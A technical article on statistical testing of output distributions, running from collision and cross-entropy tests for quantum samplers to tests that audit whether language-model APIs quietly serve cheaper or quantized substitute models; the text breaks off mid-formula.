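Detecting a smaller difference takes more draws. If a distribution has total variation distance ε from uniform, its match probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. The surplus of collisions therefore grows at least as fast as ε²m²/k, while the random scatter in their number grows as m/√k. The surplus stands out once ε²m/√k reaches some fixed value, so the number of draws needed, m, grows as √k/ε². *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) proved that counting collisions achieves this rate and that no other test beats it by more than a constant factor. The original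 analysis of the method had guaranteed success only with a number of draws that grows as √k/ε⁴, which is 10,000 times as many when ε is 0.01.

Such rates show how the number of draws grows but are a poor guide to the number itself. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a guarantee with a constant of 3,200, which is so large because the guarantee must cover every possible distribution. In the example of the missing half, the constant is about 4.

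### Known, unknown and nearly equal distributions

The table gives the standard rates for three testing problems, which *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) brings together. The last two columns omit constants and ε to show only the effect of k.

| Question | Draws, up to a constant | For k = 2⁵³ | Time at Sycamore's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a device follow a known distribution, or is it at least ε away? | √k/ε² | 9.5 × 10⁷ | 5 hours |
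| Do two devices, both unknown, follow the same distribution, or are they at least ε apart? | max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε²) | 4.3 × 10¹⁰ | 100 days |
| Is a device close to a given distribution, or far from it? | k/log k | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1,600 years |

The first rate is the one for uniformity. Testing against any other fully known distribution costs at most a constant factor more.

When both distributions are unknown, the tester doesn't know which outputs are common. A few common outputs can produce most of the collisions and hide a difference among the rare ones, so the tester has to draw enough samples to find the common ones first. Not knowing the reference distribution only doubled the number of tosses for a coin, but with 2⁵³ outputs it multiplies the number of draws by about 450. The second term in the formula is the larger one only when ε is below about 0.0001.

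The third rate applies to what most testers actually want to know. The first two problems require a test to accept only when the distributions are exactly equal, and no real device matches its specification exactly. Canonne and colleagues add that the reference itself is usually a little wrong. A tolerant test must accept any distribution within ε₁ of the reference and reject any distribution more than ε₂ away. They show that this takes, up to a logarithmic factor,

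√k/ε₂² + (k/log k) · max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²)

A very small tolerance requires no extra draws. For k = 2⁵³ and ε₂ = 0.5, that means an ε₁ of about 10⁻⁸, but raising ε₁ to 0.001 requires at least about 10¹² draws. Collisions can show that two distributions differ, but telling whether they are close or far apart amounts to estimating the distance between them, which takes nearly as many draws as learning all k probabilities.

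The same growth affects text. Price and colleagues cite the √k barrier, which is 2^(n/2) for strings of n bits, as a reason to use a language model's next-token probabilities instead of its finished outputs. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, extend the theory to strings of unlimited length by excluding the very long and improbable ones. Their rate again contains √k and k/log k, where k is now the number of strings they keep.

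### The boson-sampling dispute

Six years before Google's experiment, physicists and computer scientists argued over whether these rates made quantum sampling experiments impossible to check. The argument was about boson sampling, in which n identical photons enter a network of beamsplitters and detectors record which of its m exits they leave by. A matrix A describes the network. The probability of an outcome is the squared magnitude of the permanent of an n × n matrix, formed from the rows of A for the exits where photons appeared. The permanent is defined like the determinant but with only plus signs, and nobody knows a fast way to compute it.

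Gogolin, Kliesch and colleagues (2013), in *Boson-Sampling in the light of sample complexity*, asked how many runs it would take to distinguish a perfect boson sampler from a program that prints uniformly random outcomes. They studied "symmetric" tests, which use only how often outcomes repeat and ignore which outcomes they are. For a randomly chosen network, each outcome is so improbable that repeats almost never occur. They proved that, for nearly all such networks, the number of runs a symmetric test needs grows at least as fast as e^(n/2), where n is the number of photons. Ignoring constants, that is about 5 × 10²¹ runs for 100 photons.

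They knew that the outcome labels carry information, and in the same paper they showed that a tester who knows both distributions in full needs a number of runs that grows only slightly faster than n². But knowing the distribution means computing permanents, and the experiment is interesting because that is hard. They argued that a realistic tester is therefore hardly better off than one who has never seen A. Someone could program an ordinary computer to print random outcomes and call it a boson sampler, and a tester would need exponentially many runs to detect the fraud.

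Aaronson and Arkhipov, who had proposed the experiment, defended it in *BosonSampling Is Far From Uniform* (2013). They accepted the theorem but saw no reason to restrict the tester to symmetric tests, since A is the public input to the problem. They compared the restriction to judging a factoring program without checking whether its factors multiply to the right number. They also proved that for large random networks the output distribution's total variation distance from uniform is at least 1/9, so a fixed number of runs is enough in principle to tell the two apart, however many photons there are.

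The computing cost remained. Aaronson and Arkhipov pointed out that a permanent for 30 photons takes about 64 billion arithmetic operations, which is routine for a computer, whereas nobody can run an experiment 64 billion times. They then gave a test that needs no permanents at all:

1. For each outcome, take the rows of A for the exits where photons appeared.
2. In each row, add up the squared magnitudes of the entries.
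3. Multiply the n sums together and rescale the product so that its average for uniformly random outcomes is about 1.

Multiplying a row by some number multiplies the permanent by the same number, so outcomes with large row sums tend to be more probable. The correlation is weak, but for large random networks, a boson sampler still gives a result of 1 or more at least 11 percentage points more often than uniform noise does. By the 1/δ² law, detecting that difference takes about 125 runs at a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

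This showed that Gogolin and colleagues were wrong on the narrow question, because a fast test can tell a boson sampler from uniform noise in few runs. Passing that test is much weaker evidence that the device works. Aaronson and Arkhipov describe a program that runs quickly on a classical computer, sends each photon to an exit independently, and passes their test exactly as often as a real boson sampler. Passing shows that the output depends on the network in the right general way, but not that the photons interfere with one another. Experimenters therefore combine the test with others. *Generation and sampling of quantum states of light in a silicon chip* (2018) uses the row-norm test to rule out uniform noise and a separate Bayesian comparison to rule out photons that behave independently.

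### Certification from samples alone

Gogolin and colleagues had also warned that distinguishing a device's output from one particular alternative is much easier than certifying the device. Certification requires rejecting every distribution that is far from the correct one, including those nobody has thought of. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) makes the same distinction and classifies the row-norm test as "state discrimination", which is weaker than certification.

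Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues (2018), in *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"*, gave the certifier every advantage that was in dispute in 2013: unlimited computing power and the exact probability of every outcome. The certifier still needs exponentially many samples. For all but a fraction δ of random circuits on n qubits, the number is at least, up to a constant,

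(2ⁿδ)^(1/4)/ε²

For 53 qubits and δ = 0.01, this guaranteed minimum is only about 3,000/ε². The argument behind it also gives a minimum of about 1/√p₀ samples for a fixed ε, where p₀ is the probability of the most likely output. In a typical random circuit on 53 qubits, the most likely string is only about 37 times as probable as the average one, which raises the minimum to about 15 million samples. This minimum doubles with every two qubits added.

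The obstacle is that the distribution is flat, meaning that no output has more than a tiny probability. This has little to do with quantum physics. Hangleiter and colleagues note that a uniform distribution over equally many outputs can't be efficiently certified from samples either, although any computer can produce one. The result is awkward for quantum sampling because the proofs that classical computers can't imitate these distributions use the same mathematical property that makes them flat.

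A flat distribution inside a computation need not matter if the final answer can be checked. Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers passes through a quantum state whose measurement results are far too spread out to certify. Its user can still check the final answer by multiplying the factors, whereas random circuit sampling has no such answer to check.

### Linear cross-entropy benchmarking

Google's team used a score instead, which is easy to estimate from few draws but answers a narrower question. *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016) had introduced cross-entropy as a benchmark for quantum circuits, and the linear version is

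F = 2ⁿ · mean(P(x)) − 1

The processor produces the strings x. For each one, a classical computer calculates P(x), the probability that a perfect processor would give that string. The mean is over all the strings drawn.

The score works because a random circuit spreads its probability unevenly. The amplitudes interfere, as light does in laser speckle, and make some strings several times as probable as others. The share of strings with more than t times the average probability is about e⁻ᵗ, which is known as the Porter–Thomas distribution. Uniform noise produces every string equally often, so the mean of P(x) is 1/2ⁿ and F is 0. A perfect processor produces the more probable strings more often, which doubles the mean and makes F equal to 1. If one run in 500 is free of errors and the rest give noise, F is 0.002. In that case the score estimates the fidelity, the measure of closeness between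 quantum states used in the one-qubit tests.

Each draw contributes the value 2ⁿP(x) − 1. Google AI Quantum and collaborators (2019), in the *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"*, give the standard error of the mean over N draws as

√((1 + 2F − F²)/N)

which is about 1/√N when F is small. To put a fidelity of 0.002 five standard errors above zero, 5/√N must equal 0.002. That makes √N equal to 2,500 and N equal to 6.25 million, about 20 minutes of sampling. With the cutoff at five standard errors, however, the power is only 50%, because the estimate falls below its true value half the time. Power of 80% takes about 8.5 million draws.

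The number of possible outputs doesn't appear in this calculation. Counting collisions on the same noisy processor would take about 27 million times as many draws as a test that computes P(x). At a fidelity of 0.002, the probability that two draws match exceeds 1/k by only four parts in a million, so a surplus of five standard errors would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ draws, or a thousand years of sampling.

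The number of strings needed depends on the fidelity instead of k, through the 1/δ² law. The Google team measured a fidelity of (2.24 ± 0.18) × 10⁻³ from about 30 million strings. Two years later, a team in China ran 56-qubit circuits on its Zuchongzhi processor and measured (6.62 ± 0.72) × 10⁻⁴, according to *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021). These circuits had eight times as many possible outputs, which did not change the number of strings needed. But the fidelity was about a third of Sycamore's, which raised the number needed for the same certainty by a factor of eleven. The reported error corresponds to about 190 million strings.

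### What the score assumes

The tester must compute P(x), and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of qubits. In 2019 this was infeasible for Google's hardest circuits. The team instead scored "elided" circuits, made by removing a few of the gates that link two halves of the chip, so that a classical computer could calculate the probabilities. It also compared the scores with a prediction that multiplies the probabilities that each gate and each measurement works. *Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2022) identifies this formula as one of the foundations of the claim. *Statistical Aspects of the Quantum Supremacy Demonstration* (2020) calls the argument a bold extrapolation, since nobody could directly test the archived strings from the full circuits.

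Reading the score as a fidelity also requires faulty runs to score zero on average, as they do when their strings are unrelated to the speckle pattern. The Google team checked this in simulation. Adding a single bit-flip or phase-flip to a random circuit left a score of about 1/√(2ⁿ), roughly 10⁻⁸ for 53 qubits. They also scored measured strings against reference circuits with one wrong gate added, and the score fell by a factor of almost 100. Phase-flips just before the measurement left the score unchanged because the standard readout does not detect phases.

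Fidelity also drifts. When the team reran a 53-qubit circuit over 17.4 hours, fidelity declined and varied more than sampling noise explains, so they added a systematic error of 4.4%. They argued that drift can't produce a false positive because it multiplies the score, which would leave a score of zero unchanged. This holds as long as only the error-free part of the signal contributes to the score.

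Under these assumptions, the score shows that a small share of the output follows the right distribution, which is a much weaker claim than "the processor samples from the right distribution". If a share F of the output follows the ideal distribution and the rest is uniform, then at F = 0.002 the output has a total variation distance of about 0.37 from the ideal distribution and only 0.0007 from uniform noise. An identity test with enough draws would correctly reject the hypothesis that Sycamore samples from the ideal distribution.

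### Matching the score with the wrong distribution

Many distributions can share the same mean. Suppose a program picks at random, with equal chances, among the strings whose ideal probability is above average. Under the Porter–Thomas pattern, the mean of P(x) over those strings is exactly 2/2ⁿ, so the program earns a perfect score of 1. Yet its total variation distance from the ideal distribution is 0.33, almost as large as that of uniform noise. Drawing more samples would not lower its score. A cruder program that always prints the likeliest string scores about 36, though a single repeat would reveal it.

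Hangleiter and colleagues cite a result that cross-entropy measures do bound the total variation distance if the device's distribution has at least as much entropy, or spread, as the ideal one. The program that picks above-average strings violates this condition because it never outputs about 63% of the strings. But a tester can't check the condition from a few million samples with no repeats, and so has to assume it on physical grounds.

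Both programs would have to simulate the circuit first to learn which strings are probable, and Google's claim rested on how much computation that requires. A classical computer can also imitate a noisy processor by calculating only a fraction F of the terms in the amplitudes, which gives a fidelity of F for a fraction F of the work. The Google team estimated that even a fidelity of 0.001 would take 5,000 years on a million processor cores. They therefore took "F is at most 0.001" as their null hypothesis and rejected it at six standard errors, counting drift as well as sampling noise.

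The statistical result has held up better than the estimate of how long a classical computer would need. *Noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) algorithms* (2021) cites work by Aaronson and Gunn suggesting that no efficient classical algorithm can fake the score. "Efficient" here refers to how running time grows with the number of qubits, and at 53 qubits, better classical algorithms were enough to fake it. By 2023, according to *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim*, several groups had published classical methods ten orders of magnitude faster than those in Google's paper. That speedup reduces 10,000 years to about half a minute. A fidelity above 0.001 remains well supported, but it no longer proves that a quantum computer produced the strings.

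### Certified randomness

A score that is hard to fake quickly lets a user obtain random numbers from a quantum computer without having to trust it. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025). A client sends freshly generated random circuits over the internet to a server, which must return a string for each within seconds. Later, the client computes P(x) for a sample of the replies and checks the score. If the score is high and the replies came too fast for a classical simulation, the server must have measured real quantum states, and the results contain randomness that nobody could have fixed in advance.

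The experiment used a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine and certified 71,313 bits of randomness. A high-fidelity machine needs few samples. At a fidelity of 0.3, about 280 strings put the score five standard errors above zero. The hard part is computing P(x), for which the team used several supercomputers with a combined speed of about 10¹⁸ operations per second. The guarantee holds only against a restricted class of cheating servers and depends on how fast such a server could simulate the circuits. A better classical algorithm would therefore weaken it, as happened with Google's claim.

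## Which model is an API serving?

A customer who buys text from a language model can't see the model that produced it, much as a client who buys random numbers from a distant quantum computer can't see the machine. The customer sends a prompt and the name of a model to a provider's API, the interface through which programs use the service, and receives text. Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by quietly answering with a cheaper one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, cite an endpoint (a provider's address for one model) advertised as GPT-5 whose answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

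The customer wants to know whether the API's answers and the advertised model's answers come from the same distribution. If the customer can only collect answers from a trusted copy of the model, this calls for a two-sample test. A customer who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run a better test.

### Tokens, temperature and quantization

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta has released, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10²⁵⁵ possible sequences of 50 tokens, although the model gives almost all of them a negligible probability.

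The temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The model divides its scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token.

Quantization saves memory and computing time by storing each weight with fewer bits. Full precision (fp32) uses 32 bits per weight and half precision (fp16) uses 16, while smaller versions use 8 or 4. Rounding the weights changes every output probability a little, so a provider that serves a 4-bit version under the original model's name gives users samples from a different distribution.

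### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the customer's question into a formal test. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts. Each is a 100-character passage from Wikipedia, in one of five languages, which the model must continue.
2. Collect 250 completions from a trusted copy of the model and 250 from the API, an average of ten per prompt on each side. Each completion has up to 50 tokens, at temperature 1.
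3. Take pairs of completions of the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same token. A function that scores the similarity of two outputs is called a kernel, and this one is the Hamming kernel.
4. Combine the scores into the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two sets.
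5. Reject the null hypothesis if the MMD is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose two reference completions agree at 12 positions on average, two API completions agree at 14, and a reference completion and an API completion agree at 11. The MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

A permutation test shows how large the MMD can be by chance. The tester randomly splits the 500 completions into two new sets of 250, computes the MMD again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose MMD is at least as large as the original. This works because the labels "reference" and "API" are arbitrary if both sets come from the same distribution. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that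 the tester must shuffle the completions, not the similarity scores, because scores that share a completion are correlated. In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew fresh samples from the reference model instead of shuffling, which gave similar power.

The power was measured on models altered for the experiment, either by quantizing them or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text. The median power was 77.4% at a 5% significance level, but the results varied widely between models, as this selection shows.

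| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With 250 samples from each distribution, the test nearly always detects an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B, but it flags an 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B no more often than the unaltered model. The number of samples alone is therefore not enough to predict the test's power for a new model.

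Most APIs return text instead of tokens, which makes the comparison harder. When Gao and colleagues compared characters, the test's power to detect changes to Llama-3 8B fell to 0.62 for the watermark, 0.38 for 4-bit weights and 0.30 for 8-bit weights. Five times as many draws raised all three to at least 0.96. A swap to a different model is much easier to detect. With 250 draws compared by character, the test still caught every swap to an unrelated model and between 53% and 100% of swaps within the Llama family.

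### Exact matches and cheap kernels

An alternative to the Hamming kernel is an exact-match kernel, which checks whether two completions are identical. Given enough draws, it detects any difference between two distributions. It amounts to the collision counting used on quantum samplers, and it likewise needs too many draws when there are many possible outcomes. If each position had just two equally likely tokens, a 50-token completion would have 2⁵⁰ versions, and at the √k rate the test would need tens of millions of draws per prompt. With ten draws, usually no completion repeats. The MMD is then zero for the original sets and for every shuffle, so the test can't reject.

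In the experiments, the exact-match test had a power of 0.04 to 0.05 on Wikipedia prompts in all five languages, in cases where the Hamming test reached 0.79 to 1.00. The exact-match test did better on programming problems, where a model often writes the same opening lines. It detected 4-bit quantization there 77% of the time.

The Hamming kernel needs few draws because it discards most of the information. Up to a constant, its MMD is the sum over all positions and tokens of

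(P(token at position) − Q(token at position))²

where P and Q are the two models. The kernel compares how often each token appears at each position, and ignores which tokens appear together. Suppose one model writes "AA" or "BB" with equal probability, and another writes "AB" or "BA". They never produce the same output, so their total variation distance is 1. But each letter has a probability of ½ at each position in both models, so the true MMD is zero and more draws don't help. The standard basis hides a flipped sign in a qubit in the same way.

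Half precision (fp16) may be a real example. The Hamming test was much weaker at telling fp16 from fp32 than at detecting other changes, and its power rose only slowly with more draws. Other two-sample tests reached full power on the same pair with enough draws. Gao and colleagues conclude that the two versions differ in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture well.

A kernel that takes little compute can also pick up differences that hardly matter. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that the Hamming test flagged one provider's version of Mistral in 100% of trials. The API left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

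### Thirty-one Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers that advertised four Llama models. They didn't want to flag a provider merely for using half precision, so they compared each endpoint with both fp32 and fp16 copies of the weights and rejected only if it differed from both. The significance level was 1%. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected.

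The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four from Perplexity and all four from Amazon Bedrock. Some deviations were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A flag means that the distribution is different, not necessarily worse. On programming problems, the test always flagged the versions of Llama-3.1 8B from Perplexity and Fireworks. Perplexity's version was right 6% of the time and Fireworks' version 68%, compared with 67% for the original.

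The 20 passes are weaker evidence than the 11 flags because the audit required an endpoint to differ from two references and used a stricter significance level, both of which lower the test's power. Under these rules, an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B almost never failed, and an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B failed 12% of the time. Some providers may therefore have served 8-bit versions of the small models undetected.

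### Replacing only some of the answers

A provider doesn't have to replace every answer. If it sends a share ρ of requests to a substitute R and the rest to the advertised model P, the customer draws from the mixture

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR

For any event, the difference between Q and P is ρ times the difference between R and P, so the total variation distance also shrinks by the factor ρ. Under the 1/δ² law, a test that compares averages or frequencies then needs 1/ρ² times as many draws as it would for a full replacement. If the substitute changes the rate of some common feature from 50% to 70%, detecting a full replacement with 80% power takes about 49 draws, and detecting a 10% replacement takes about 4,900.

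The MMD follows the same rule. It measures a squared difference, so a 10% replacement reduces it to a hundredth of its value under full replacement. The random error in its estimate is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so an audit that needs 250 draws to detect a full replacement needs about 25,000 for 10% and 2.5 million for 1%.

The main obstacle to detecting 10% substitution is that a test sensitive enough to do so will also detect many harmless differences between providers. Cost is a smaller problem. Gao and colleagues paid $0.14 for the Wikipedia audit of the most expensive endpoint, so a hundred times as many draws would cost about $14.

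Some substitutes can be detected from a single answer, and then the 1/p law applies. Zhang and colleagues call an answer a "tell" if it is very unusual for the advertised model. If a share q of the substitute's answers are tells, each request produces one with a probability of at least ρq, which replaces p. The number of draws needed then grows as 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ². With ρ = 10% and q = 50%, a test that rejects at the first tell needs about 60 draws for 95% power. But to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% over 60 draws, the advertised model must produce tells in fewer than about 1 in 1,200 answers. By the rule of three, confirming that takes around 3,600 answers from the advertised model without a single tell.

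Zhang and colleagues asked commercial models for random strings of digits and mixed the answers of different models. For the typical pair of models, they needed about 64 requests when the substitute gave 5% of the answers, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. The number halves each time the share doubles, as the 1/ρ rule predicts. With this many requests, a mixed batch of answers has a 95% chance of ranking as more suspicious than an unmixed one, but the figures don't come with a fixed false-alarm rate.

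For real audits, Zhang and colleagues recommend a version of the test that fixes the expected rate of tells in advance. This protects better against false alarms, but the 1/ρ² rule applies again. With 80 requests and 30% substitution, this version had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The average covers 218 of the 272 pairs they tried. It excludes 54 hard pairs, many of them closely related models, which are natural substitutes for a provider that doesn't want customers to notice a change in quality.

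### Ranking each answer

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test with partial substitution in mind. It needs a local copy of the model, and it uses ordinary user prompts so that a provider can't easily recognize an audit. For each of 100 prompts, the tester collects one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy, then scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. At each position in an answer, the tester ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable under the local model and records the rank of the chosen token. The score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks.

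The tester then ranks the API's answer among the 100 local ones. If all the answers come from the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks over 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the power over all shares of substituted answers from 0% to 100%. For 4-bit versions, the average was 0.39 for Gemma, 0.64 for Llama and 0.59 for Mistral. The Hamming test reached 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 with the same number of API requests. Neither test, nor a third they tried, scored above 0.09 for the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. A test at the 5% level that ignored the data would score 0.05, so the tests essentially failed to detect these substitutions, even when they affected every answer.

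### One-word answers

Long completions make auditing hard because they almost never repeat. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, avoids this problem by asking questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100." Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. In 30 tries, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. Because there are so few common answers, counting them reveals the distribution.

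Bruckner put 40 questions to 165 models, usually 30 times each. The questions asked for ten kinds of answer, including numbers, colors, animals and cities, in each of four languages. A model's 40 answer distributions are its fingerprint. He measured the distance between two fingerprints with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between answers from two different models.

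An audit accepts an endpoint if its fingerprint is close enough to the reference. A looser threshold accepts more impostors, and a stricter one rejects more genuine models. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. It was 7.3% with all 40 questions (about 600 requests), 10.6% with eight questions (about 120 requests), and 23.3% with a single question.

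An error rate of 7.3% is low for such a cheap test, but too high to accuse a provider on the test result alone. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model. The test would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 of the 950 that serve the right model, so most of the flagged endpoints would be false positives. The test is better used to choose endpoints for a closer look.

The comparison was also easy because the genuine pairs were two halves of one collection, gathered over the same period from the same mix of providers. A real auditor takes the reference from one provider and tests another. When Bruckner did this, the probability that a randomly chosen impostor lay further from the reference than a genuine model fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The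 fingerprint can't show whether those ten pairs include substitutions or only reflect legitimate differences in how providers run a model. The impostors in the trials were also complete replacements, so the error rates don't apply to a provider that replaces one answer in ten.

An audit like this repeats the same question many times, so it also depends on the provider computing a fresh answer for each request. If the provider stored an answer and sent it again, the draws would be dependent and the distribution would look too narrow. Bruckner looked for suspiciously fast, identical answers and found no sign of reused answers.

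### Honest providers also differ

The tests so far check whether two distributions are equal, and with enough draws they nearly always reject equality. For example, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, then asked again with a trivial change of wording. The share of "yes" answers rose from 87.0% to 94.8%. Detecting a gap of that size at 80% power takes about 210 draws of each version. They collected 168,700 of each, which left no doubt that the distributions differ, although no user would care about the change in wording.

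They solve this with a composite null hypothesis, which allows a whole set of distributions. They sample several wordings that a user would consider equivalent and estimate the share of "yes" answers for each. The test rejects the null only if the new question's share is far from all of these estimates. The test loses power as the number of wordings grows, because it becomes more likely that one estimate lands close to the new question's share by chance.

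For an API, the set has to contain every legitimate way of serving the model. Honest providers choose different temperatures. Some never sample the least likely tokens, some penalize repeated words, and some add a hidden system prompt before the customer's text. They rarely document these choices. The composite null in Gao and colleagues' audit had only two members, the two precisions they allowed. Their test detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 in at least 97% of trials, so it would flag an honest provider that used another temperature almost as reliably as a dishonest one.

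### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this larger set. It assumes that a provider's settings shift all of its answers together, while a substitute model adds a few answers that still look odd after the tester allows for that shift.

The tester needs the weights of the advertised model and runs them locally. The text from the API goes through the model token by token, and the model gives the probability it would have assigned to each token at a temperature T. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of that probability, so rare tokens have a high surprisal. The model's probabilities also give the surprisal to expect at each position and its variance. The score of an answer is

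z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal)/√(total variance)

A score of 3 means that the answer surprises the model by three standard deviations more than its own writing would on average. The audit then has three steps:

1. Try temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keep the one at which the scores of all the answers add up to almost zero. This absorbs most of the shift from the provider's settings.
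2. Count the answers that still score above 3.
3. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which differed in temperature, penalties, system prompt and precision. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 honest audits and found the count that at most 5% of the audits exceeded. They used the largest of these counts as the threshold. For 200 requests, it was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and answer length.

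The tests covered two advertised models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, each with answers of at most 30 tokens and with answers of up to 400. On 26 endpoints judged honest from the providers' documentation and a short check, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The power measurements used mixtures of real API answers from substitutes and locally generated answers from the advertised model. The main substitute for Qwen was its previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, and the main substitute for Gemma was a model from the same family that is cheaper to run.

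| Advertised model and substitute | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 25% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers, main substitute | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, long answers, main substitute | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, short answers, main substitute | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, long answers, main substitute | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
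| Qwen, long answers, previous release from its developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Mei and colleagues ran the Hamming and rank-based tests on the short answers with the same set of honest configurations. Both tests had zero power with 200 requests and 10% substitution. A threshold high enough to pass every honest temperature is too high to detect 10% substitution. API-TAIL without its temperature step has the same problem, and its power fell to zero in three of the four settings.

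The developers of the winning test made this comparison and had to adapt the other two tests for it. For example, they gave the Hamming test two answers per prompt instead of ten to stay within 200 requests. They also ran the Hamming test on Qwen with ten answers per prompt and a smaller set of honest configurations, and it still had zero power when 25% of the answers were replaced. The earlier tests were built for a narrower null hypothesis, and these results don't contradict their success in that setting.

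Like the cross-entropy score for Sycamore, API-TAIL looks up the probability of each draw and doesn't need any output to repeat. The lookup takes little compute here. An audit takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor and costs less than $0.16 in API charges.

Like that score, API-TAIL misses a substitute that writes only text to which the advertised model assigns high probability, because such text never adds to the count. This might explain the last row of the table, for which Mei and colleagues give no reason. The test detected the same previous release 69% of the time when another provider served it, so the platform's settings probably caused the difference.

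The false-alarm rate depends on the list of legitimate configurations. When Mei and colleagues left out the five configurations that use penalties, the test flagged the endpoint of Qwen's own developer in 26.9% of audits with short answers, compared with 3.5% when those five were included. An honest provider with a setting missing from the list could be flagged just as easily. One Qwen endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Endpoints with 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short answers, so an auditor who regards 4-bit service as cheating would need a different test.

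The method needs the model's weights, so it works only for open models. Many APIs return the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, but these can't replace the weights because the evidence lies in the unlikely tokens. With only those 20, the method's power on Qwen's long answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08. Outside auditors don't have the weights of closed models such as GPT or Claude, so they have to compare an API's answers with those from the developer's own API.

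## Two inference engines running the same weights

An auditor who has a model's weights still has to run them, and the program that runs them, called an inference engine, affects the output distribution. The engine loads the weights, groups incoming requests and generates text for each one. Two open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, should in theory produce the same distribution when given the same weights and settings. Price and colleagues measured a total variation distance of 0.586 between the two engines' distributions of 500-token stories from a small model. Someone who saw a single story and made the best possible guess would name the right engine (1 + 0.586)/2, or 79%, of the time.

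The measurement took about 1,000 stories, although there are far too many possible stories to list. This was possible because a tester can look up the probability of any output and restart the model from any point in that output, neither of which a quantum processor allows.

### The probability of a whole output

At each step, a language model reads the text so far, the prefix, and converts its token scores, known as logits, into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The engine adds the chosen token to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output x with n tokens is therefore a product:

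P(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

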